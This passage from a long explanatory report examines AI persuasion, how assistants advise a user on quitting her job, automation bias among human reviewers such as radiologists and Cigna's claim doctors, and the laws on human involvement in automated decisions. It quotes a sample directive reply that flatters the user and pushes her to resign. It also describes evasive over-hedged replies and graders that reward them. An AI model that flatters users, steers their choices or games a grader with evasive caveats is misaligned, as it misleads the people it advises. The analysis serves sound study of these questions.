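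Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the position, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favor after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

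The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster than a person can.

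These models had instructions to persuade, and the clerk's assistant presumably has none. She also knows far more about her job than most people know about a given policy, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). So the size of the effect doesn't carry over to her decision, but the mechanism might. If she receives 300 words in favor of leaving, with ten reasons, she probably won't check them all, and the assistant's opinion could settle the matter even though she is free to reject it. Shorter replies would reduce the problem by giving her a better chance to argue back. They wouldn't remove it, because even the AI that wrote short, slow replies had about as much influence as a champion debater.

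### Should she resign on Friday?

An assistant could answer the clerk in at least three ways. The first is directive:

> Yes, resign on Friday. Your manager is toxic and people like that never change. You deserve better. I've written the letter for you. Send it at 9 a.m., before the team meeting, and don't agree to a call with personnel.

This reply has several features that Sharma, McCain and their co-authors found in the conversations that concerned them. It judges someone the assistant knows only from the user's account, flatters the user, and tells her what to say and when to say it. It also ignores her savings, yet she might well rate it positively.

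The second is evasive:

> Leaving a job is a personal decision that only you can make. Both leaving and staying have advantages and disadvantages. You may want to consider your finances, well-being and long-term goals. A careers adviser or someone you trust could help you decide.

Nothing in it is false, and nobody could accuse the company of making her choice for her. But she already knew her finances mattered, which is why she mentioned them.

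The third is frank and leaves the choice with her:

> I think you should leave, but not this Friday. Two months of bad sleep is serious, and I can see why you want out. But your savings would last about four months, and you haven't started looking. I'd apply for jobs now and pick a date when you'll resign even without an offer. I'd change my mind if your health is getting worse or someone could help with the rent. I've only heard your side, and I don't know how quickly payroll jobs come up near you. If you still want to resign on Friday, I'd check your notice period first. I can help with the letter either way.

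Both the second and third replies acknowledge her right to decide, but only the third uses what she said. It divides £6,000 by £1,500 and tells her the result, gives an opinion with reasons, and names the facts that would change it. She can therefore find and correct any mistake, whereas the evasive reply gives her nothing to correct. For example, the assistant may not know that her sister has offered her a room or that a former colleague has a vacancy.

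One way to test a reply for evasiveness is to change the facts. If the clerk had two years of savings and a job offer, the third reply would have to change, probably to "yes, resign". All of the evasive reply and most of the directive one could stay the same, which suggests that those two are more alike than they sound.

Offering to help with the letter "either way" also matters, because if the help depended on her taking the advice, the assistant would be using it as leverage. In the third reply, the assistant warns her once and then treats Friday as a real option, roughly as both companies' rules on risky choices require.

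### When withholding a view fails the user

An assistant can give its opinion and still respect someone's autonomy. The clerk asked about her plan for Friday because she wanted to find out whether it had a flaw, and if the assistant says nothing useful, her plan stays as it is. A friend who noticed that her money would run out in four months but kept quiet out of respect for her freedom would have let her down.

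Some measures of autonomy could still favor the evasive reply. When a user deferred a value judgement to Claude, the automated grader used to test the preference model treated a direct answer as disempowering, but could count refusing or redirecting the user to her own values as safe. Sharma, McCain and their co-authors report that the grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who trained a model to satisfy such a grader could end up with one that gives evasive replies, or directive replies with a polite sentence at the end.

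Asking questions is better than giving an opinion, at least at first. In the laboratory study in *Thinking Assistants*, participants considered whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One chatbot was told to reply only with a reaction of a few words and then an open question, and to avoid giving any information or advice. That could help someone who doesn't yet know what she wants, but a chatbot under those instructions couldn't point out that the clerk's savings would last four months.

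As with symptoms, an assistant may have to ask about facts the user hasn't mentioned. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) assessed real conversations twice, first without and then with information about the user. In one case from India, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to someone who wanted to tone their muscles. The advice scored 6 in the first assessment, which found only a minor risk of injury. It scored 1, well within the high-risk range, once the assessment included the user's history of surgery on the small intestine. Career advice can go wrong in the same way. If the clerk's visa depends on her job, the frank reply above is dangerous, and the assistant could have learned about the visa by asking one question.

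A stronger argument for reticence is scale. A friend who is biased toward quitting affects a few people, but a widely used model with the same bias could push thousands toward resigning, and none of them would see the pattern. Evasive answers have the same problem, since they leave thousands of people without a warning they needed. The developer can at least test for bias by giving the model many versions of the clerk's situation, with different savings and prospects, and checking whether its advice changes when it should.

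An assistant has less reason to offer a verdict when the facts are settled and the choice depends only on the user's priorities. Suppose the clerk has a firm job offer that pays £400 a month less but would let her collect her children from school. The assistant can't know how much she values those afternoons, but it can point out that she has mentioned the children five times and the money once, and let her decide what that means.

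The right reply also depends on how often she asks. A frank opinion on one resignation is ordinary advice, but if she asks every evening how to answer each email from her manager, frank answers could become part of a habit of handing decisions over. The assistant would then do better to ask what she is inclined to write before commenting on it, much as some study modes ask a student for an attempt first. It can notice the habit only if it remembers earlier conversations, but that memory could also give it more influence over what she does next, if the British trial is a guide.

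## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

People who ask an AI system for advice about their own affairs can ignore it, and they live with the result themselves. When a professional uses software to help decide about someone else, he usually protects that person by checking the output before it takes effect. This check helps only if he corrects more errors than he introduces.

### When review adds errors

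Suppose a health insurer's program recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Doctors review every recommendation and correct 30% of the errors, which leaves 35, but they also wrongly override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19. The total is 54 errors, four more than with no review. More careful doctors, who correct 60% of the errors and wrongly override only 1% of the correct recommendations, would bring the total down to 29.5 on average.

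| | No review | First group of doctors | More careful doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 0 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Total errors | 50 | 54 | 29.5 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 34 | 39.5 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct outputs overridden > correct outputs ÷ errors

The required ratio is 950 ÷ 50 = 19. The first group's ratio is 30 ÷ 2 = 15, which is too low, while the more careful doctors' ratio is 60, which is high enough. But if the insurer improves the program until it gets only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, the required ratio rises to 99, and the careful doctors would turn 10 errors into about 14. Reviewers who reduce a program's errors can therefore start adding to them once the program improves, unless they learn to override it less often.

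A simple count also gives all errors equal weight. If the 15 errors the first group corrected were refusals to pay for cancer treatment, and the 19 they added were payments of small bills the insurer didn't owe, the review was probably worthwhile despite the higher total.

### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest evidence on how many errors reviewers correct, because researchers can plant wrong suggestions and compare the reviewers' answers with a known diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust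 the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate overall accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the two less experienced groups did worse than the fake product, and the most experienced group barely beat it. They rejected a fair number of good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones.

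*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The radiologists were responding to a simulation, and hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures also compare how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well they would have done alone.

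A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it did the mammogram readers, but the groups were so small that the difference may not mean much.

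Reviewers can examine and reject a false alarm, but when software wrongly reports that nothing is there, they have to find the problem themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which such reports cut the median share of cancers that readers detected from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at fewer places and for less time. This suggests that part of the problem arises before reviewers weigh the evidence, because they can't assess an area they never looked at.

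These studies used suggestions about images. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models could worsen the bias, since fluent prose may convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Outside radiology, the broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

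People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after it buys a program would therefore usually see an improvement, but might never learn that the program alone would have done better.

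The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
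| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This hypothesis is plausible, and it is bad news for human review as a permanent safeguard, because the gains appeared mainly where people still outperformed the AI.

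Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the latest run covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers did the audits themselves and checked only 30 papers at each stage.

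The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the earlier one, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the newer one, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a reader and a program will catch each other's errors.

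### Why reviewers go along with the software

Reviewers outside the laboratory usually have less time than participants in an experiment. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes this point about the people who check automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

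Time targets harm review more than a heavy workload alone does, because disagreeing with the software usually takes longer than agreeing. A target of 40 cases an hour allows 90 seconds for each. If an override takes ten minutes to write up, three overrides use half the hour, and the reviewer has to rush the other 37 cases or miss the target. This pressure can lead him to approve cases he doubts, even if he doesn't trust the software.

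A reviewer may also have nothing to check the output against. Radiologists in a British evaluation, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), had the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed each chest X-ray in isolation. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it. If they had seen only the X-ray and the software's output, they would have had much less reason for confidence. The evaluation recorded how they felt, which doesn't show that their overrides were correct.

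Doctors' early wariness was partly about liability. If the patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the software's bad advice has an excuse, but one who wrongly overrode it has to explain why she thought she knew better. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, one of four stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow advice she thinks is slightly worse for the patient.

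Accountability can also make reviewers more careful. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography study, that automation bias may decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. Reviewers who expect questions about every bad outcome, including those where they agreed with the software, have a reason to look closely, but reviewers who are questioned only about their overrides may be safer if they stop overriding.

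### What an emergency dispatcher has to have seen

The information a reviewer needs may not be in any file. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed a Welsh ambulance control centre to find out where AI might help, before anyone had built a system for it. The centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A critical-care clinician and an experienced allocator work together in 12-hour shifts, monitoring the changing list for the about 15 incidents a day where a patient is likely to benefit from a mobile team with the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit.

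Most of the communication that Wilson and his colleagues observed was between these two people, who used most of it to keep their shared understanding of events up to date, often without being asked. The clinicians also work shifts in the field teams, so they know what a team can do when it arrives.

*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary of human-factors research, states that people who are out of the loop understand the situation less well and perform worse when they have to take over. Suppose software recommends sending a helicopter to a road accident and asks a clinician to approve. To judge the recommendation, she needs to have followed the call as new details came in, and to know which teams are free and whether another incident may soon need them more. Someone who joins at the last step and sees only that call and a score could have the same qualifications and the same right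 to refuse, but no good grounds for refusing.

Clinicians reviewing recommendations also can't catch a patient the software overlooks unless they still watch the full list. High accuracy wouldn't rule out such misses, because a program that never recommended sending a team would be right about more than 99% of calls. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier emergency dispatch system that had impressive test results but didn't improve decisions in real use. They think the first of three decision steps in the Welsh process is the most promising place for unobtrusive help, but they haven't tested a system there.

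### Bulk approval at Cigna

Reviewers sometimes have almost no chance to catch errors. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes how the American health insurer used a system called PXDX. The system compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the claim's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to sign the refusal.

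According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 refusals took about ten seconds. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that refusing payment after a service doesn't deny care. Patients later sued. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the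 claim before approving a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm".

The company has a point about simple mismatches. If a policy doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor has to refuse the claim however long she studies it. But some refusals depended on the patient's record. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Even on Cigna's account of the process, the first doctor probably didn't have the information she needed to catch the error.

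Few such errors would be found unless someone looked for them. One company document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so a low number of reversals would be very weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong.

The courts haven't settled who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let part of the suit continue. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows the two sides still questioning witnesses in August 2026.

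### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that if review works this badly, requiring it may do more harm than having no rule. Green surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The rules then make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased risk score by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that in Green's account the law helps create it.

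Green's argument is most convincing for systems that an agency could not defend without a human reviewer. If a program makes too many mistakes to be allowed to refuse benefits by itself, the whole case for using it depends on the reviewer's ability to catch them. His argument is weaker where the alternative is an official working without software, since people with AI do better on average than people alone. An agency could honestly adopt a program on that basis, as long as it didn't also promise that its staff would catch the program's errors.

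An agency could redesign the review by giving officials fewer cases, showing them evidence the software lacks, or making them answer before they see the recommendation, as in the cognitive forcing experiment. It could also divide the work so that the software does only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and her co-authors favor this approach, but only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain was not statistically significant. In their 2026 analysis, division of labor was associated with better results but was not shown to cause them.

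Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public should then have a chance to review and approve the justification democratically. If Cigna had been a government agency, this process would have quickly exposed its reviews of 1.2 seconds per case. But the evidence could go out of date each time the vendor updates the software, and a small town council can't easily run a trial with enough officials to learn anything. A legislature might also approve a bad system because it saves money.

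The two replies fit together, since an agency that redesigns its review still has to find out whether the new version works.

### Testing whether review is meaningful

The most direct test is for the insurer to slip wrong recommendations into its doctors' normal work, count how many they correct, and intercept the decisions before they reach a patient. A precise estimate would require many planted errors. If doctors catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which covers both very good and rather poor reviewers. The planted errors also have to resemble the program's real ones, because a doctor who catches an obvious typing mistake might still miss an unusual reason for a blood test.

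The measured rate of automation bias also depends on how researchers score the answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI, so separating its influence from ordinary error requires answers to similar cases from people who saw no suggestion.

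Override rates are easier to collect, so organisations may be tempted to measure nothing else. In the example at the start, the first group of doctors overrode 34 recommendations and the more careful group 39.5, which would look almost the same on a manager's chart. Yet the first group made the results worse, while the more careful group cut errors by about 40%. An override rate near zero is a warning sign unless the software is almost perfect, but a higher rate isn't evidence of good review until someone checks which overrides were right. The same applies to tutors who approve an AI's messages to students. The insurer also has to check a sample of the approvals, because they contain the uncorrected errors.

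Time per case can show that no review took place. If a file takes three minutes to read and the typical decision takes ten seconds, reviewers usually aren't reading the files. Longer times don't prove that reviewers are considering the case, and the measure loses much of its value if reviewers know about it and leave files open while doing something else. A company can also use the same records to reward speed, as Cigna's scorecards show.

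An independent first judgement provides more information than any of these. The reviewer records an answer, sees the software's output and then confirms or changes the answer. Once the correct answer is known, researchers can count how often the output led reviewers to correct a wrong answer and how often it led them to abandon a right one. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) used this sequence with radiology residents and also asked why they changed their minds. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Final ratings alone would not have revealed these changes in confidence, which matter because a falsely confident doctor may not order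 another test.

Judging a case before seeing the system's answer takes reviewers time, so an organisation might require it for only one case in 20. It should also keep a record of both answers. Turchi and colleagues, who studied why people and AI together so rarely outperform the better of the two alone, argue that tracking who contributed what becomes essential when someone has to justify a decision later.

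### Should the more accurate system decide?

A critic could accept all of this and still conclude that the reviewer should be removed. If the program alone gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong and the reviewed process gets 54 wrong, having a doctor review and sign the decisions means that four more people in every 1,000 receive the wrong one.

This is a good argument against defending review on grounds of accuracy when the figures show otherwise, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The 50 errors are errors by some standard, and for many decisions the standard is part of the dispute. Whether a blood test was "medically necessary" depends on how much uncertainty a patient should have to live with, and no test set can establish that a company has a legitimate right to choose the answer. Even if a program is right about 999 claims in 1,000, that right could still be in question, and so could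 accountability. Accountability requires that the patient can find someone who must explain the refusal and has the power to reverse it.

Legitimacy and accountability don't require a doctor to check every output, and a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds provides neither. If these are the reasons for involving people, the insurer could automatically pay the claims the program approves, since those patients have no refusal to contest, and have doctors decide the rest with the file open. If the program approves 900 of 1,000 claims, the same doctors can spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. The insurer would pay some bills it doesn't owe, but it could sample the approvals to estimate how many.

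That arrangement depends on one outcome being nearly harmless to everyone except the organisation. It wouldn't work for bail, where releasing a defendant can endanger other people and detaining him takes away his freedom. A judge may have to decide every bail case, even if a program predicts reoffending better than she does. If so, the court should measure how many more mistakes this causes and publish the figure, so that the people those mistakes harm can object.

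## Legal duties and liability for the human decision

Some laws require a person to make a decision even where software would make fewer mistakes. To apply them, a court or regulator has to work out whether the software only advised or in effect made the decision. A doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't settle this, because the doctor can sign without reading the file.

### When a score counts as a decision

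Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, such as a website automatically refusing someone credit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The decision still needs safeguards, which normally include a right to reach a human being and contest the outcome.

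Companies could try to avoid the rule by having one firm calculate a score and an employee of another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender turned down a woman known only as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

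The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically. The score had a significant effect because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when it was too low.

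The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have supplied it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

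Under the ruling, an agency whose scores have this effect may still produce them, but only under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, and advice when it goes to a bank whose staff weigh it against payslips and savings. SCHUFA can't tell which by inspecting its own software. The Court also gave no figure for "strongly". A simple rate of agreement would have the same weakness as an override rate, so it would be more informative to check whether a loan officer's evidence against the score ever changed the result.

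The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to a simpler arrangement when it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". CNIL had received the complaint from more than 170 drivers. *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, says human review would have helped Uber only if it had been effective and able to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Board's notice of the fine reports that the incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

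### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

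The new articles also allow much more automation. An organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, reach a human and contest it. Tight restrictions apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records, and it can't rely on the legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The law firm Mills & Reeve warns in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain, because those safeguards still apply.

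Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The reviewer must do this for every person, so checking one case in 20 doesn't make the other 19 decisions human ones. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement, because the designer has no influence over an individual case.

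When the ICO examined recruitment software, most employers thought they were using it for decision support. Their managers saw each applicant's score and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose screen marks candidates red, amber or green. He is trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to reject the candidates.

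So a single hiring round can include both human and automated decisions, and the applicants the software ranked lowest are the most likely to get an automated one. An error also matters most for them, because an unfairly low score has already lost them the manager's attention. The same ICO report cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Those employers may be in a better legal position than the manager with the red candidates, provided they offer the safeguards. He owes his applicants the same safeguards but has no reason to offer them if he believes he is deciding for himself.

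The test could still change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not meaningful. In *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO was still calling its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. That code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

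The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approved every decision without reading it would meet that standard, because the officer had the opportunity to reject them.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates the software and the organisation that uses it, before anyone has made a decision. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

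The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

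Article 14 names automation bias, particularly in systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. But the provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias. An on-screen warning might meet this requirement, though the evidence on general warnings suggests it wouldn't change much. Awareness is also hard to verify. A radiologist could describe automation bias correctly in a training quiz and then accept the next wrong suggestion. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards yet for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether an overseer recognises the bias.

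The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is more concrete. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match. The rule is less useful if both saw the software's answer first, because that answer could lead them to make the same mistake.

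Neither article mentions time for review. An employer could appoint a well-trained manager with full authority to override the system and then give her 400 applications to review in one morning. A regulator could argue that she lacks "necessary support" or that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that speed. The employer could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

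The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide rule on whether a person must be involved in such a decision.

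### Software that a doctor can check

American law draws a similar line for medical software when it determines which programs count as medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software that meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
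- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its results. A program that advises patients directly fails the third, because the exemption covers only software that advises health professionals.

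The last criterion comes closest to a legal definition of advice. A program that suggests an antibiotic could meet it by showing the guideline it applied, the patient's kidney function and allergies, and any missing test results. A program that shows only "sepsis risk: 87%" gives the doctor very little to review. The FDA's guidance also takes urgency into account, since a doctor with two minutes to act can't examine the basis of a recommendation even if the screen displays it.

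The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. The earlier version excluded software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The revised version gives developers more room to offer just one where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, because adding bad treatments to a list wouldn't make a doctor more independent. But a single recommendation makes the explanation more important, since the doctor has no second option to compare it with.

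The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let a doctor do, so software can qualify even if no doctor ever opens its explanation. A hospital could therefore use exempt software in the way the British regulator criticised in recruitment, with staff glancing at a recommendation and clicking "accept".

### Decisions that American states reserve

Several American states instead specify which decisions a human must make and who is qualified to make them. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to review claims. Software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

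Only refusals are reserved for professionals, so an insurer can still approve claims automatically and keep its doctors' time for possible refusals. The professional must also consider the patient's history, which makes it harder to comply by signing refusals in bulk. Bulk signing may still be hard to detect, because the patient sees only the refusal and a professional's name.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from communicating with clients as a therapist would, as well as from making independent therapeutic decisions. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Therapists can still use it for work such as scheduling and notes. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, so a chatbot's legal position may depend on whether someone calls its conversations therapy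 or spiritual guidance.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has also prohibited developers and deployers from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that an AI system holds a health care licence or that a licensed person is providing its advice. A chatbot called "Dr Hale" could break this rule even if all its answers were correct. But the rule doesn't require the company to have a real doctor provide or review the answers.

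The laws differ in what an inspector would examine, and each leaves room for a different kind of empty review.

| Rule | What an inspector would examine | How a poor review might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether software alone produced the decision, or a score that others strongly rely on | The bank overrides a few scores to show that it doesn't always follow them |
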